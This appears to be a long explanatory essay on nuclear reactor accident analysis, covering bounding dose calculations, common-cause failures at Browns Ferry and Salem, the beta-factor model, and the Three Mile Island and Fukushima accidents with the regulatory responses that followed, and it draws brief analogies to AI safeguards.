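A simplified calculation shows how the parts fit together. It assumes a reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, with its site boundary 1,000 meters away, and counts only iodine-131, one of the most important isotopes for this dose. The inventory, leak rate and weather come from TID-14844, and the release fraction comes from the 2026 draft. At first, the calculation assumes that nothing removes iodine from the air inside the containment.

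1. The core holds about 25,000 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt, or 85 million curies. (The curie is a unit of radioactivity.)
2. The fuel releases 59 percent of this into the containment, or about 50 million curies.
3. At 0.1 percent per day, one part in 12,000 leaks out in two hours, or about 4,200 curies.
4. A person directly downwind, in still-ish air moving at one meter per second, breathes in about one part in four million of that, or 0.00105 curies.
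5. Each curie inhaled gives an effective dose of about 33,000 rem, so the person receives about 35 rem.

The plant fails this analysis, but it could pass if the applicant moved the boundary out to about 1,250 meters, built a containment that leaks 0.07 percent per day, or added sprays that wash at least 30 percent of the iodine out of the air. A real analysis includes many other isotopes, so the plant would need larger changes than these. DiNunno and colleagues estimated that sprays and filters could reduce the iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The analysis also assumes the usual single failure in the systems that clean the air.

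Several of the assumptions are pessimistic. The wind never shifts, the person never takes shelter, and the leak rate does not fall as the pressure in the building drops. DiNunno and colleagues thought the constant leak rate alone might overstate the dose by a factor of five to ten.

### The containment that never fails

The analysis makes one very optimistic assumption, that the containment is intact and leaks no faster than its design allows. If the building were wide open in the example above, all the airborne iodine could escape instead of one part in 12,000, and the same arithmetic would give about 420,000 rem. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that a containment failure at the outset would raise the consequences by "many orders of magnitude," but they left such a failure out of their calculation.

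The obvious objection is that this method hid the chance of containment failure. It assumes a meltdown but also assumes that the containment survives, although the AEC's advisory committee feared in 1966 that a meltdown might destroy it. The method calculates the dose if the containment holds, without estimating how likely that is. Someone who saw only the final figure could easily mistake it for the worst case.

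Defenders of the method can reply that it forced designers to build a barrier whatever they believed about accidents. According to the 2026 draft, analysts assume the melted-core release, even though emergency cooling should prevent it, to test the containment and other safety systems. An engineer who was certain the cooling could never fail would still have to build a tight containment. This is an advantage over a list of accidents, where a convincing argument that an event cannot happen removes the need to prepare for it.

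The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which badly damaged the core, is some evidence for the reply. In its 2026 licensing proposal, the NRC puts the highest whole-body dose to any individual at about 0.1 rem and cites this to illustrate how conservative the 25 rem test is. Because the containment building held, the low dose is better evidence for the value of a containment than for the bound.

The reply explains why the barrier exists but only partly answers the objection. The dose test limits how much the containment may leak, but it does not determine what heat or pressure the building must survive, which is what matters after a meltdown. When the NRC helped choose the 10-mile emergency planning zone around large plants, it did consider accidents in which the containment fails or the release bypasses it. But a plant can pass the dose test without that analysis.

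### How much of the list comes back

The bound also depends on knowing how damaged fuel behaves. The 1962 figure of 1 percent for solids is about one-fiftieth of the 2026 draft's figure for cesium. DiNunno and colleagues warned that the release of long-lived material could in theory be up to 99 times what they assumed. Iodine dominated their inhalation dose, so the underestimate mattered less for the dose test than it would for land contamination, which the test does not measure.

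Later researchers corrected such figures by studying particular accidents. The release fractions in the 2026 draft come from simulated accident sequences in current reactor designs, within stated limits on the fuel's enrichment and time in use. They do not cover fuel that mixes uranium and plutonium oxides. The draft also requires any alternative source term to represent a range of credible severe accidents. The applicant no longer has to list the ways a core could melt, but the researchers who derived the release fractions had to choose which accidents to simulate.

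The core's inventory of radioactive material is the only part of the calculation that doesn't require a list of accident causes. Physicists can calculate the inventory closely from the reactor's power and operating history, and a reactor cannot release more than it contains. This limit makes it possible to bound the consequences of an accident without knowing its cause. The closest counterpart for AI would be a limit on a model's capabilities.

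### Sorting sites by unmitigated dose

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a test that no longer assumes an intact containment. The test, part of a wider licensing overhaul, would sort new power reactors into two tiers by their "unmitigated" dose at the boundary of the exclusion area. Reactors below 25 rem would be in Tier 1 and could use less prescriptive siting rules. The others would be in Tier 2.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes how the draft guidance defines the term. The analyst assumes that a severe external hazard, such as an earthquake, has caused widespread failure of the plant's structures and equipment. Only the inherent physical and chemical properties of the radioactive material can limit the release, although the analyst may consider how hot the material would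 get without cooling. The resulting dose determines how strong the plant must be. Parts whose failure would do more harm must withstand rarer and more severe events.

This test is demanding even for small reactors. With the same weather and distance as before, the dose from a 10-megawatt reactor that had built up its full inventory of iodine-131 would stay below 25 rem only if the fuel released less than about 1.2 percent of that iodine. The test therefore favors fuel that retains its radioactive material when it overheats.

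The committee supported the graded approach but questioned whether the definition was complete. The method has worked well at Department of Energy facilities other than reactors, where the analyst starts from the quantity of hazardous material on hand. In a reactor, the chain reaction can add energy. If something increased the reaction rate and the control rods did not shut it down, the committee wrote, the resulting event could be far more severe than a loss of cooling. This matters most in some microreactor designs. The committee asked the NRC to clarify the draft guidance on whether and how an applicant should include such an event.

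The answer could change a reactor's tier, because a violent surge in power might drive out material that the fuel would retain if it only overheated. Even after assuming that every safeguard has failed, the analyst has to decide what the reactor does next in order to estimate how much escapes. The NRC would need to specify which events the analysis must consider.

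## Browns Ferry and Salem: one cause that disables redundant equipment

The proposed siting test assumes widespread damage, but most of the accident analysis assumes only a single failure. That assumption does not hold in a common-cause failure, in which one cause also disables the remaining equipment. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a fire disabled both halves of a reactor's emergency cooling equipment. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, worn parts jammed both circuit breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically.

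### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, two of the three boiling-water reactors at Browns Ferry were running at full power, and the third was under construction. Units 1 and 2 shared a control room. Cables from its control panels fanned out to the rest of the plant from the cable spreading room below, many of them through a wall into the Unit 1 reactor building. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), workers had opened a seal in that wall to add cables and were resealing it. They checked for air leaks by holding a candle to the temporary seal and watching the flame.

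Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (2001) reconstructs the fire. Candles had already started two small fires in the room about two days earlier. At around 12:20 p.m. the flame ignited the seal's polyurethane foam. The air pressure was lower in the reactor building, so the fire soon spread to the far side of the wall, where it burned along cable trays 20 to 30 feet above the floor. The workers beat at the flames with a flashlight and emptied several extinguishers, and about 15 minutes passed before anyone told the control room.

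Soon afterwards, alarms indicated that emergency cooling pumps had started, although the reactor's water level was normal. The operators stopped the pumps, but the pumps started again. At 12:51 the operators scrammed Unit 1. The fire could not prevent this because the control rods go in when they lose electrical power. But the decay heat still had to be removed. Within minutes, several electrical boards had failed and the last main feedwater pump had stopped. Valves in the main steam lines then closed, cutting the reactor off from the condenser, which normally receives its steam. The high-pressure emergency pumps would not start.

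One small high-pressure pump, which normally supplied water to the control rod drives, still worked. The operators turned it up to more than 100 gallons per minute, which no procedure told them to do. By about 1:30 they could see this was not enough. The condensate booster pumps, part of the plant's ordinary steam cycle, could deliver far more water, but only at a much lower pressure. The operators could still control four of the 11 relief valves, so they opened those to let steam out until the pressure was low enough for the booster pumps to push water in. The water had fallen from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

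At around 6 p.m., fire damage cut off the air supply to those four valves as well. The pressure climbed back to 600 pounds per square inch, the booster pumps became useless, and the operators had to rely on the small pump again until colleagues restored the valves almost four hours later. The fire lasted much longer than it needed to. The local fire chief recommended water at about 2 p.m., but plant staff refused because of the electrical equipment. They allowed it at about 6:40, and the fire was out by 7:45.

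The fuel was undamaged and the plant released no radioactivity, but accounts of the safety margin differ. Sandia National Laboratories concluded that the improvised use of the small pump probably saved the plant from core damage. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) maintained that adequate cooling was always available and that the operators had considerable flexibility. The operators did have other options. They had discussed pumping in river water, which would have meant opening two valves by hand in a less smoky part of the building. But the accident analysis would not have credited most of this flexibility, because it came from ordinary plant equipment and improvised uses of it.

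### How the fire reached both divisions

The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, more than 600 of them safety-related. According to the NRC's evaluation, the designers had split each unit's electrical equipment into two divisions so that the plant would stay safe if it lost either one. Each division served its own core spray system, which sprays water onto the fuel, and its own residual heat removal system, which can inject water and carry away decay heat. Earlier analyses had found that one division was enough, so on paper core spray and residual heat removal more than met the single-failure criterion.

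The NRC found that the biggest losses came from the cables to indicator lamps. The lamps showed whether breakers were open or closed, and their cables ran from the electrical boards that control the plant's motor-operated valves. A resistor in each lamp circuit was supposed to isolate it from the control circuit, so the designers treated the lamp cables as belonging to neither division. As a result, lamp cables from both divisions' boards ended up in the same trays. When the insulation burned off, short circuits in these cables disabled boards in both divisions.

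Metal conduits were the next most important cause. Conduits containing safety cables from both divisions ran close to the trays, which were full of burning insulation, and the metal protected the cables only briefly. Finally, some cables from opposite divisions shared a tray, against the plant's own rules.

Only the shared safety cables were a construction error. Even if the builders had followed the rules, the fire could still have disabled equipment in both divisions through the lamp circuits and the conduits.

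Fire was already a known hazard. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) recounts that one of the general design criteria adopted in 1971 required designers to minimize the probability and effects of fires. The original safety review of Browns Ferry had also considered electrical damage, but less than the fire caused. The reviewers had missed how a burning cable tray could affect both divisions. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), the report of the NRC's special review group, conceded that many things the fire had made obvious "were not evident previously."

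### Two jammed breakers at Salem

Salem Unit 1 is a pressurized-water reactor. Electricity holds its control rods above the core, and in 1983 this current passed through two breakers in series. If either opened, the rods would fall. The breakers were therefore redundant, and the plant could scram automatically even if one stuck closed.

The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* describes two failures of the automatic scram at Salem. On February 22, 1983, during startup at 20 percent power, an electrical fault upset the plant and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The protection system correctly sent a signal to scram, but neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the level falling and scrammed the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Because the reactor did shut down, nobody noticed that the automatic scram had failed, although control room indications and computer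 data showed it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The operators restarted the plant. On February 25, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again, and the operators scrammed the reactor 25 seconds later.

The manual scram worked because it used a second mechanism. Each breaker had an undervoltage device, designed to open the breaker when the device lost power, and a shunt coil, designed to open it when the coil received power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices, whose latches had jammed, while the manual switch also operated the shunt coils. Like the control rods at Browns Ferry, the undervoltage devices were fail-safe in that a power cut should have triggered them, but this did not protect against a stuck latch.

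The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the jamming to excessive wear from improper maintenance. What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* adds that the plant had no adequate preventive maintenance program and had paid too little attention to information from the manufacturer. Both breakers had the same design and were poorly maintained, so when one was worn enough to stick, the other probably was too.

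According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, the NRC had already received reports of similar failures in which only one breaker of a pair stuck. These reports were warnings, because a worn part in one breaker is a good reason to suspect the other. Someone thinking in terms of single failures could still have found them reassuring, since the other breaker had worked each time.

The NRC later estimated a chance of about 0.5 percent that the two events together would have ended in core damage, assuming a one-in-ten chance that the operators would fail to scram by hand. The model was not built for a reactor at such low power, so it may well overstate the danger. At higher power, the danger at Salem could have been greater. Hotter water normally slows the chain reaction, which limits the power if the rods stay out, but the plant had reported before the first event that hotter water would speed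 up the reaction in its core under some conditions. Under those conditions, and with enough power, the pressure might have exceeded 3,200 pounds per square inch, more than the NRC counted as tolerable in its model.

### The beta factor

Engineers can put a number on shared weaknesses. Suppose a plant has two identical trains, each a full set of equipment that can do the job alone. As with the two pumps earlier, if each fails independently on 1 percent of demands, both fail on one in 10,000. The beta-factor model instead assumes that some fraction of each train's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable all the trains together. With *Q* as the chance that one train fails, the chance that both fail is

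βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both trains, and the second is the chance that both fail separately. If beta is 10 percent, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the second is 0.009² = 0.000081. Both trains then fail about once in 900 demands, 11 times as often as if their failures were independent, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of those failures.

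A third identical train changes the second term to a cube, which makes it negligible, but does nothing to the first.

| Arrangement | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10 percent of failures in identical trains are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical trains | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three identical trains | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| Two identical trains and a different one that fails on 1 demand in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,250 |

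The third identical train should have made the system 100 times more reliable, but it reduces the failure rate by only about 7 percent. The last row assumes that the different train shares no weakness with the other two. If so, adding it lowers the failure rate far more than adding a third identical train, even though the different train fails ten times as often. The owner could also reduce beta directly, for example by having different crews maintain the two trains. Halving beta to 5 percent would cut the failure rate to one in 1,700 without any new equipment. The same arithmetic applies to other redundant defenses, including AI safeguards that one method of attack could defeat together.

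Salem's breakers show how large the effect can be. In the NRC's model, the first breaker fails on 0.15 percent of demands, but once it has failed, the second has a 19 percent chance of failing too. Both therefore fail about once in 3,500 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in 440,000 demands.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every train. A real one might leave the third working, in which case the extra train would help more than the table suggests. Beta also has to come from records of equipment failing together, and there are few of these for any one type of component. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) refers analysts to a database of common-cause failures for methods and data. But a number from past experience is an average. It could be much too low for a plant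 whose two divisions run through one tray, and the analyst could not tell from the calculation that the tray needed checking.

Even so, the beta factor, unlike the single-failure criterion, can account for shared causes that nobody has identified, as long as they occur about as often as they have in the past.

### Separation for fires, diversity for failed scrams

In November 1980 the NRC published Appendix R, a set of fire rules for plants operating before 1979, which covers redundant shutdown equipment in the same part of a plant. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a document from the antinuclear campaign group NIRS, describes one way to comply, which is to keep the redundant circuits at least 20 feet apart with nothing combustible between them and to install smoke detectors and automatic suppression. Fire barriers are an alternative. According to an NRC evaluation that NIRS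 quotes, the requirement extends to associated circuits whose short circuits could disable the equipment. That would include lamp cables like the ones at Browns Ferry.

The strength of this rule is that it doesn't depend on how the fire starts. An engineer can put 20 feet between two cables without imagining a worker with a candle. But moving cables in a finished plant is difficult. At Browns Ferry, the owner found 90 conduits running too close and parallel to cable trays, and planned to move 44 of them before restarting. It relied on a fire-retardant coating and sprinklers for others, and the NRC accepted that "complete physical independence cannot be achieved." More than 30 years after the fire, some areas of Browns Ferry still relied on manual actions by operators instead of separation, according to the evaluation quoted by NIRS. Since 2004 the NRC has also let owners use fire modeling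 and risk analysis in place of the prescriptive rules.

Separation would not have helped at Salem, because the latches on the two breakers would have worn out even if the breakers had been in different buildings. The remedy was diversity, or using equipment that works in different ways. The simplest change was to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well as the undervoltage devices, and the NRC followed up to make sure other plants did the same.

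The NRC had been considering a broader rule for years on anticipated transients without scram, the contested case of a disturbance in which the scram fails completely. According to the NRC's *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, the agency set up a task force in July 1982, seven months before Salem, to settle the matter, and added a second one immediately after the February 25 failure. It adopted the resulting rule, section 50.62 of its regulations, in 1984.

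Section 50.62 requires every pressurized-water reactor to have equipment, different from the normal scram system, that automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and shuts off the turbine. This limits the pressure surge if the rods stay out. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, diverse scram system. Boiling-water reactors need a diverse way to insert the rods, a system that injects boron, and equipment that lowers the power by automatically stopping the pumps that recirculate water through the core. Salem's reactor came from Westinghouse, so the rule did not require a second scram system there.

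The rule did not make a failed scram a full design-basis accident. The new equipment must be reliable and independent of the existing scram system, but it does not have to survive a single failure, and the owner does not have to analyze the event with the usual pessimistic assumptions. This was a sensible compromise because it gave plants some protection against a failed scram at much lower cost than a third set of safety-grade equipment.

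The best protection combines diversity with separation, since two very different pumps will both stop if their cables burn in the same tray. When the owner of Browns Ferry looked for weaknesses in the fire-fighting system after 1975, it found that the power cables for all three fire pumps ran through one tunnel. It proposed adding a diesel-driven pump in another location, with a different source of water.

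### Does the definition already cover this?

Someone defending the single-failure criterion could say that neither event shows a flaw in it, only that analysts applied it badly. The fire was one occurrence, and the definition counts everything it disabled as a single failure. On this view, a plant that could lose both divisions to the fire did not meet the criterion, even if it was documented as meeting it.

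This is a fair reading of the definition, but it gives little help to an analyst who has not spotted the connection before the accident. The people who reviewed Browns Ferry believed that a resistor separated the lamp circuits from the controls, so they saw no connection to count. Analysts using more modern methods can also miss one. Sandia National Laboratories found that probabilistic fire studies do not consider cables that builders misrouted, and thought this reasonable because it knew of no other case.

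Salem is an even harder case for this defense, because it is unclear what the "occurrence" would be. The breakers had been wearing out for some time, and no separate event disabled them on February 22, when the plant needed them. If years of poor maintenance count as one occurrence, then any two components that the same people maintain could fail together, and a strict analyst would have to treat them as one component. Few plants with identical pumps or breakers could then meet the single-failure criterion. In practice, analysts avoid this by counting only the shared causes they can name, so the definition misses the rest.

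Accidents have taught analysts where to look for connections between redundant equipment. Requiring diverse equipment can also protect against a shared cause that nobody has identified, but someone still has to decide what counts as diverse. In March 1983, weeks after Salem, the owner of San Onofre in California reported failures in the scram breakers of two reactors, according to the NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983). General Electric made those breakers, and Westinghouse made Salem's. A plant with one of each would have looked diverse, but both types relied on an undervoltage device to open automatically, and that was the part that had failed.

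## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: accidents outside the analyzed list

The fuel stayed intact in the accidents at Browns Ferry and Salem. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted, and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, three reactors melted down. Both accidents started with something the designers had considered, a loss of feedwater at Three Mile Island and a tsunami at Fukushima. The analysis failed to protect the two plants for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

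### A small leak at Three Mile Island

The main feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized-water reactor, stopped at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls this pressure. The valve should have closed about 10 seconds later, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*, but it stuck open. The control room instruments indicated that it was closed.

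The emergency feedwater pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because someone had left valves closed in both lines, probably after a test two days earlier. The operators found the closed valves and opened them after eight minutes. Investigators concluded that this delay did little direct harm, though it added to the confusion.

The operators' worst mistake came from a misleading water level. A pressurizer normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. If water fills the tank, small changes in temperature can cause large swings in pressure, so operators learned to avoid filling it. At Three Mile Island the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising its level while the reactor was losing water. No instrument showed the level in the reactor vessel,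 and the operators assumed that a full pressurizer meant a covered core.

Less than five minutes into the accident, the operators cut back the emergency injection. Later they turned off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating because the pressure was low. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of its capacity, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by a local watchdog group. After 2 hours and 22 minutes, someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, but by then the top of the core was out of the water.

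| What happened | What the licensing analysis assumed |
| --- | --- |
| Main feedwater stopped. | The same. This was a listed event. |
| Closed valves blocked both emergency feedwater lines. | At least one line would work, because the analysis started with both in service and took away one component. |
| A relief valve stuck open. | Small leaks were listed, but analysts concentrated on broken pipes, where the pressurizer level would fall along with the pressure. |
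| Operators cut back the emergency injection. | The pumps would start automatically and keep running. |
| The leak lasted more than two hours. | The injection pumps would replace the lost water for as long as necessary. |

The emergency pumps could have handled the leak. Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a group critical of the plant, thinks the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the owner if the operators had left the pumps on. The plant had redundant pumps, as the single-failure criterion requires, but the same few operators controlled all of them and shared a mistaken belief about where the water was. Their mistake was a common cause of failure, like the lamp cables at Browns Ferry, but it fell outside the definition of a single failure.

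Operators had made the same mistake before. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the injection. That reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel was unharmed. Early in 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same error at higher power could uncover the core, and proposed new instructions for operators. The company had not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident began.

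### What the list missed and what it got right

One reading of the Three Mile Island accident is that the list of analyzed accidents was wrong. Regulators and vendors had spent a decade arguing about a break in the largest pipe in the plant, but a leak through a small valve led to the core melting. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin took roughly this view in a 1980 inquiry commissioned by the NRC. As Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) recount in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, Rogovin's report recommended expanding the range of design-basis accidents and relying heavily on quantitative risk analysis. The 1975 risk study had already found that small leaks contributed more to the danger than large breaks did.

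The other reading starts with the containment building, which its designers had sized for the steam from a large pipe break, a much more violent event than the leak that occurred. Nearly ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the overheated cladding burned inside and briefly raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch, roughly half the building's design pressure. More than a year later, the building still held so much radioactive krypton that the owner vented about 43,000 curies of it to clean up. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people around the plant at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

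The second reading is correct about the building, but the operators had learned nothing about a slow leak from preparing for a large break. The building's success also involved some luck, because nobody had designed it for that much hydrogen. It had strength to spare only because it was designed to withstand the large amount of steam that the assumed pipe break would release. Some radioactivity still escaped it, because it did not seal automatically at the start of the accident and pumps sent contaminated water to the building next door.

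The NRC responded by requiring about 120 actions per plant. Miller and colleagues note that some of these had no clear connection to the accident, and that the agency later removed them because they did little for safety. A new kind of emergency procedure best addressed the operators' problem. The old procedures required operators to identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it. The new ones, which the industry developed in the 1980s, are based on symptoms. If the core is losing its cooling, the operators restore it, whatever the cause, so the procedures can be used even in an accident that nobody has analyzed. They work only if the instruments measure the right thing, so plants also needed better ways to tell whether water covered the core.

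### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

Fukushima Daiichi had six boiling-water reactors on Japan's northeastern coast. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running on March 11, 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore. The plant initially responded as designed. Those three reactors shut down, and when the earthquake cut off power from the grid, emergency diesel generators started at all six units.

Within an hour, a tsunami more than 14 meters high reached the site. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had protected it against one of about 6 meters. Seawater flooded generators, switchboards and pumps, and Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current (AC) power, a condition called station blackout. Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators, at Unit 6, could still supply power. It was cooled by air, so it didn't need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had wrecked.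 Air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 also survived, but they couldn't supply power because their switchboards had flooded.

Units 1, 2 and 3 then failed one at a time as their remaining cooling stopped. According to Miller and colleagues' early timeline, the water in Unit 1 had dropped below the top of the fuel by about 5 p.m. the same day. Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on the reactor's own steam and needed no AC power. Unit 3 lost its cooling after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 71, and core damage soon followed. At Units 5 and 6, which had been shut down for maintenance, operators connected the surviving generator to both reactors and saved them.

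The Fukushima containments performed worse than the one at Three Mile Island. They were Mark I containments, with about one-sixth the volume of a large pressurized-water reactor's containment. The pressure in Units 1, 2 and 3 rose substantially above the design value. Operators needed to let the gas out, but the vents had valves that ran on AC power. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings and exploded at Units 1 and 3. Unit 4's building also exploded, although its reactor held no fuel. Investigators later traced that hydrogen to Unit 3, which shared exhaust piping with Unit 4.

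This was common-cause failure on a larger scale than at Browns Ferry. Miller and colleagues list four things that kept the power off. Flooding disabled the emergency generators and the switchboards that would have distributed power from any source. The shaking damaged the grid connection, and the destruction around the plant may have slowed the people trying to help. Accident analysis normally considers one reactor at a time, but at Fukushima the crews of several reactors needed the same roads, equipment and people at once.

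### What TEPCO knew about larger tsunamis

TEPCO's original design, from the 1960s, allowed for a tsunami of about 3 meters, based on the waves that a 1960 earthquake in Chile had sent across the Pacific. By 2002 the company had roughly doubled that figure. In the same year, a Japanese government panel concluded that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the northeastern coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied this to Fukushima Daiichi and calculated that water could reach 15.7 meters. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in the year 869. TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's assumption and asked a civil engineering society to study the method. TEPCO had built no new defenses by March 2011.

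Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented." NRC commissioner Stephen Burns later cited this judgment in a dispute over US rules, as the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear reports in *NRC Commissioners in partisan vote slash agency rulemaking on severe accident upgrades* (2019).

In 2022, however, Japan's Supreme Court found that the state was not liable for the Fukushima accident. The real tsunami was much larger than the one in the 2008 calculation and came from a different direction, so a seawall designed for the calculated wave would probably not have kept the water out. One justice dissented, arguing that the government should also have required watertight buildings, which could have protected the equipment behind the wall. The dissent seems stronger as engineering, because a wall has to be the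 right height, while a watertight door in front of a switchboard helps against waves of many heights and directions.

US plants are open to a similar error. The NRC's design criteria require protection against the most severe natural events in the historical record, with a margin because the record is short and inaccurate. A few centuries of records can miss an event that happens once in a thousand years, and nobody can say exactly how much margin makes up for that. Miller and colleagues found that two reactors on the same US site could have different design floods, depending on when each got its license. Some plants relied on sandbags and temporary walls to protect against flooding.

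### Three ways a list can fail

At Three Mile Island, the analyzed list was missing a sequence. It included the first event and small leaks, but nobody had analyzed a leak that would mislead the operators into turning off the pumps. Analysts can fix this kind of gap by adding the sequence once someone has thought of it, or once it has happened elsewhere without doing much harm, as it had at Davis-Besse.

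Fukushima's list included tsunamis but underestimated their height, so a more imaginative search for hazards would not have helped. TEPCO needed to revise its estimate when the evidence changed, which is a matter of management as much as of analysis. The revision would have been expensive, the evidence was disputed, and the old estimate had official approval.

The design limit can also lie at a cliff edge, where a slightly more severe event does far more damage. The clearest example is Units 5 and 6, which stood on higher ground than the others. Miller and colleagues estimate that the water there was only about 1 meter deep, compared with about 5 meters at Units 1 to 4, but it ruined much of the units' critical safety equipment and left only one generator to prevent a blackout from which they had no means of recovery. Electrical equipment fails once water reaches it, so the first meter of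 water did most of the damage.

Plants have more margin against earthquakes than against floods. US nuclear equipment is unlikely to fail until shaking reaches about twice the design level, and shaking that strong is 5 to 10 times rarer than shaking at the design level. Suppose a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an earthquake beyond its design level and the same chance of a flood beyond its design level. An earthquake would then threaten the equipment about once in 5,000 to 10,000 years. If there is no margin above the design flood level, a flood would threaten it once in 1,000 years, which is 5 to 10 times as often.

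An engineer can find a cliff edge without knowing how likely the event is, by pushing the calculation past the design-basis limit and seeing how quickly things get worse. European regulators required plant owners to do this after Fukushima, in "stress tests". The usual design-basis analysis stops at the limit, so a plant that passes it could be just short of a cliff edge.

Stopping at the design basis can also mislead the public. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* (2012), a post on an environmental law blog, compares the design basis to a levee built for the 100-year storm. The chance of a flood is 1 percent every year, but people behind the levee think they are safe for a century. Over 40 years, the length of an initial US reactor license, the chance is about 33 percent. Reactors have to withstand much rarer floods than this, but people can misunderstand their design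 basis in the same way.

### Four to eight hours without power

In 2011 the United States already had a rule for station blackout, the loss of both the grid and the emergency generators. The NRC had added the rule to its regulations as section 50.63 in the 1980s, because studies suggested that blackout was a significant risk. Blackout did not become a design-basis event, and the NRC's usual quality assurance rules did not apply to the equipment for handling it.

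Under section 50.63, a plant must be able to cool its core and keep its containment intact for a set time without AC power. The time depends on four things:

- how many emergency power sources the plant has
- how reliable they are
- how often it is likely to lose the grid
- how long it would probably take to get the grid back

The NRC's method for setting how long a plant must be able to cope without AC power can give anything from 2 to 16 hours. The result for every operating plant was between 4 and 8 hours. Fukushima's Units 1 to 4 were without AC power for many days.

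The times are short because the method's estimate of how often a plant might lose the grid includes high winds and snow but not earthquakes and floods. The method also assumes that the loss of the grid is independent of the state of the plant, so that a storm can bring down power lines but not damage the generators. Workers can probably repair one of two unrelated failures within a few hours, but repairs may take longer if one flood has caused both and left the switchboards under seawater. The sequence was on the US list, but with a duration that suited only its milder causes.

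A second set of US rules came closer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC required plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fires or explosions. Owners bought pumps and other equipment that could cool the fuel without the plant's own electrical system. But they only needed enough for one reactor, and they did not have to protect it from floods or earthquakes. Miller and colleagues mention guidance for storing it at least 300 feet from the equipment that an explosion might destroy, but that distance would not protect it from a flood.

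### The "patchwork" and the Commission's answer

The NRC's Near-Term Task Force, a group of senior staff that included Miller and Cubbage, reported four months after the Fukushima accident. It concluded that a similar sequence was unlikely in the United States and that US plants posed no imminent risk, but it called the agency's approach a "patchwork." The approach centered on the original list of design-basis events, which had hardly changed since the 1960s and 1970s. The NRC had added rules for particular problems, such as blackouts and failed scrams, and left much of the preparation for core melting to voluntary industry programs.

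Their objection had a practical basis. Inspectors paid less attention to the added rules than to the original list, and little attention to the voluntary programs, which had no requirements to inspect against. For example, after research showed that the small Mark I containments were likely to fail in a meltdown, every US owner voluntarily installed a stronger vent. The designs varied, and some vents needed AC power to open, so they might have been useless in a blackout, when a plant would need them most.

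The task force proposed a new legal category of "extended design-basis" requirements, with its own quality standards. For blackouts, it proposed that installed equipment keep each reactor safe for at least 8 hours, that portable equipment extend this to 72 hours, and that off-site help arrive by then. To avoid the cliff edge, owners would put the 8-hour equipment in watertight enclosures or about 5 to 6 meters above the design flood level.

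The height was a compromise to avoid years of flood studies. It would not have been enough at Fukushima, where the tsunami exceeded the design protection by about 8 meters. The watertight enclosure is better, for the same reason as the watertight door.

On March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the tsunami, the Commission ordered every plant to prepare to cope without its installed AC power "for an indefinite period of time," in the words of the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). The same day, it ordered better water-level instruments for spent fuel pools and asked owners to reevaluate their plants' earthquake and flood hazards using current methods.

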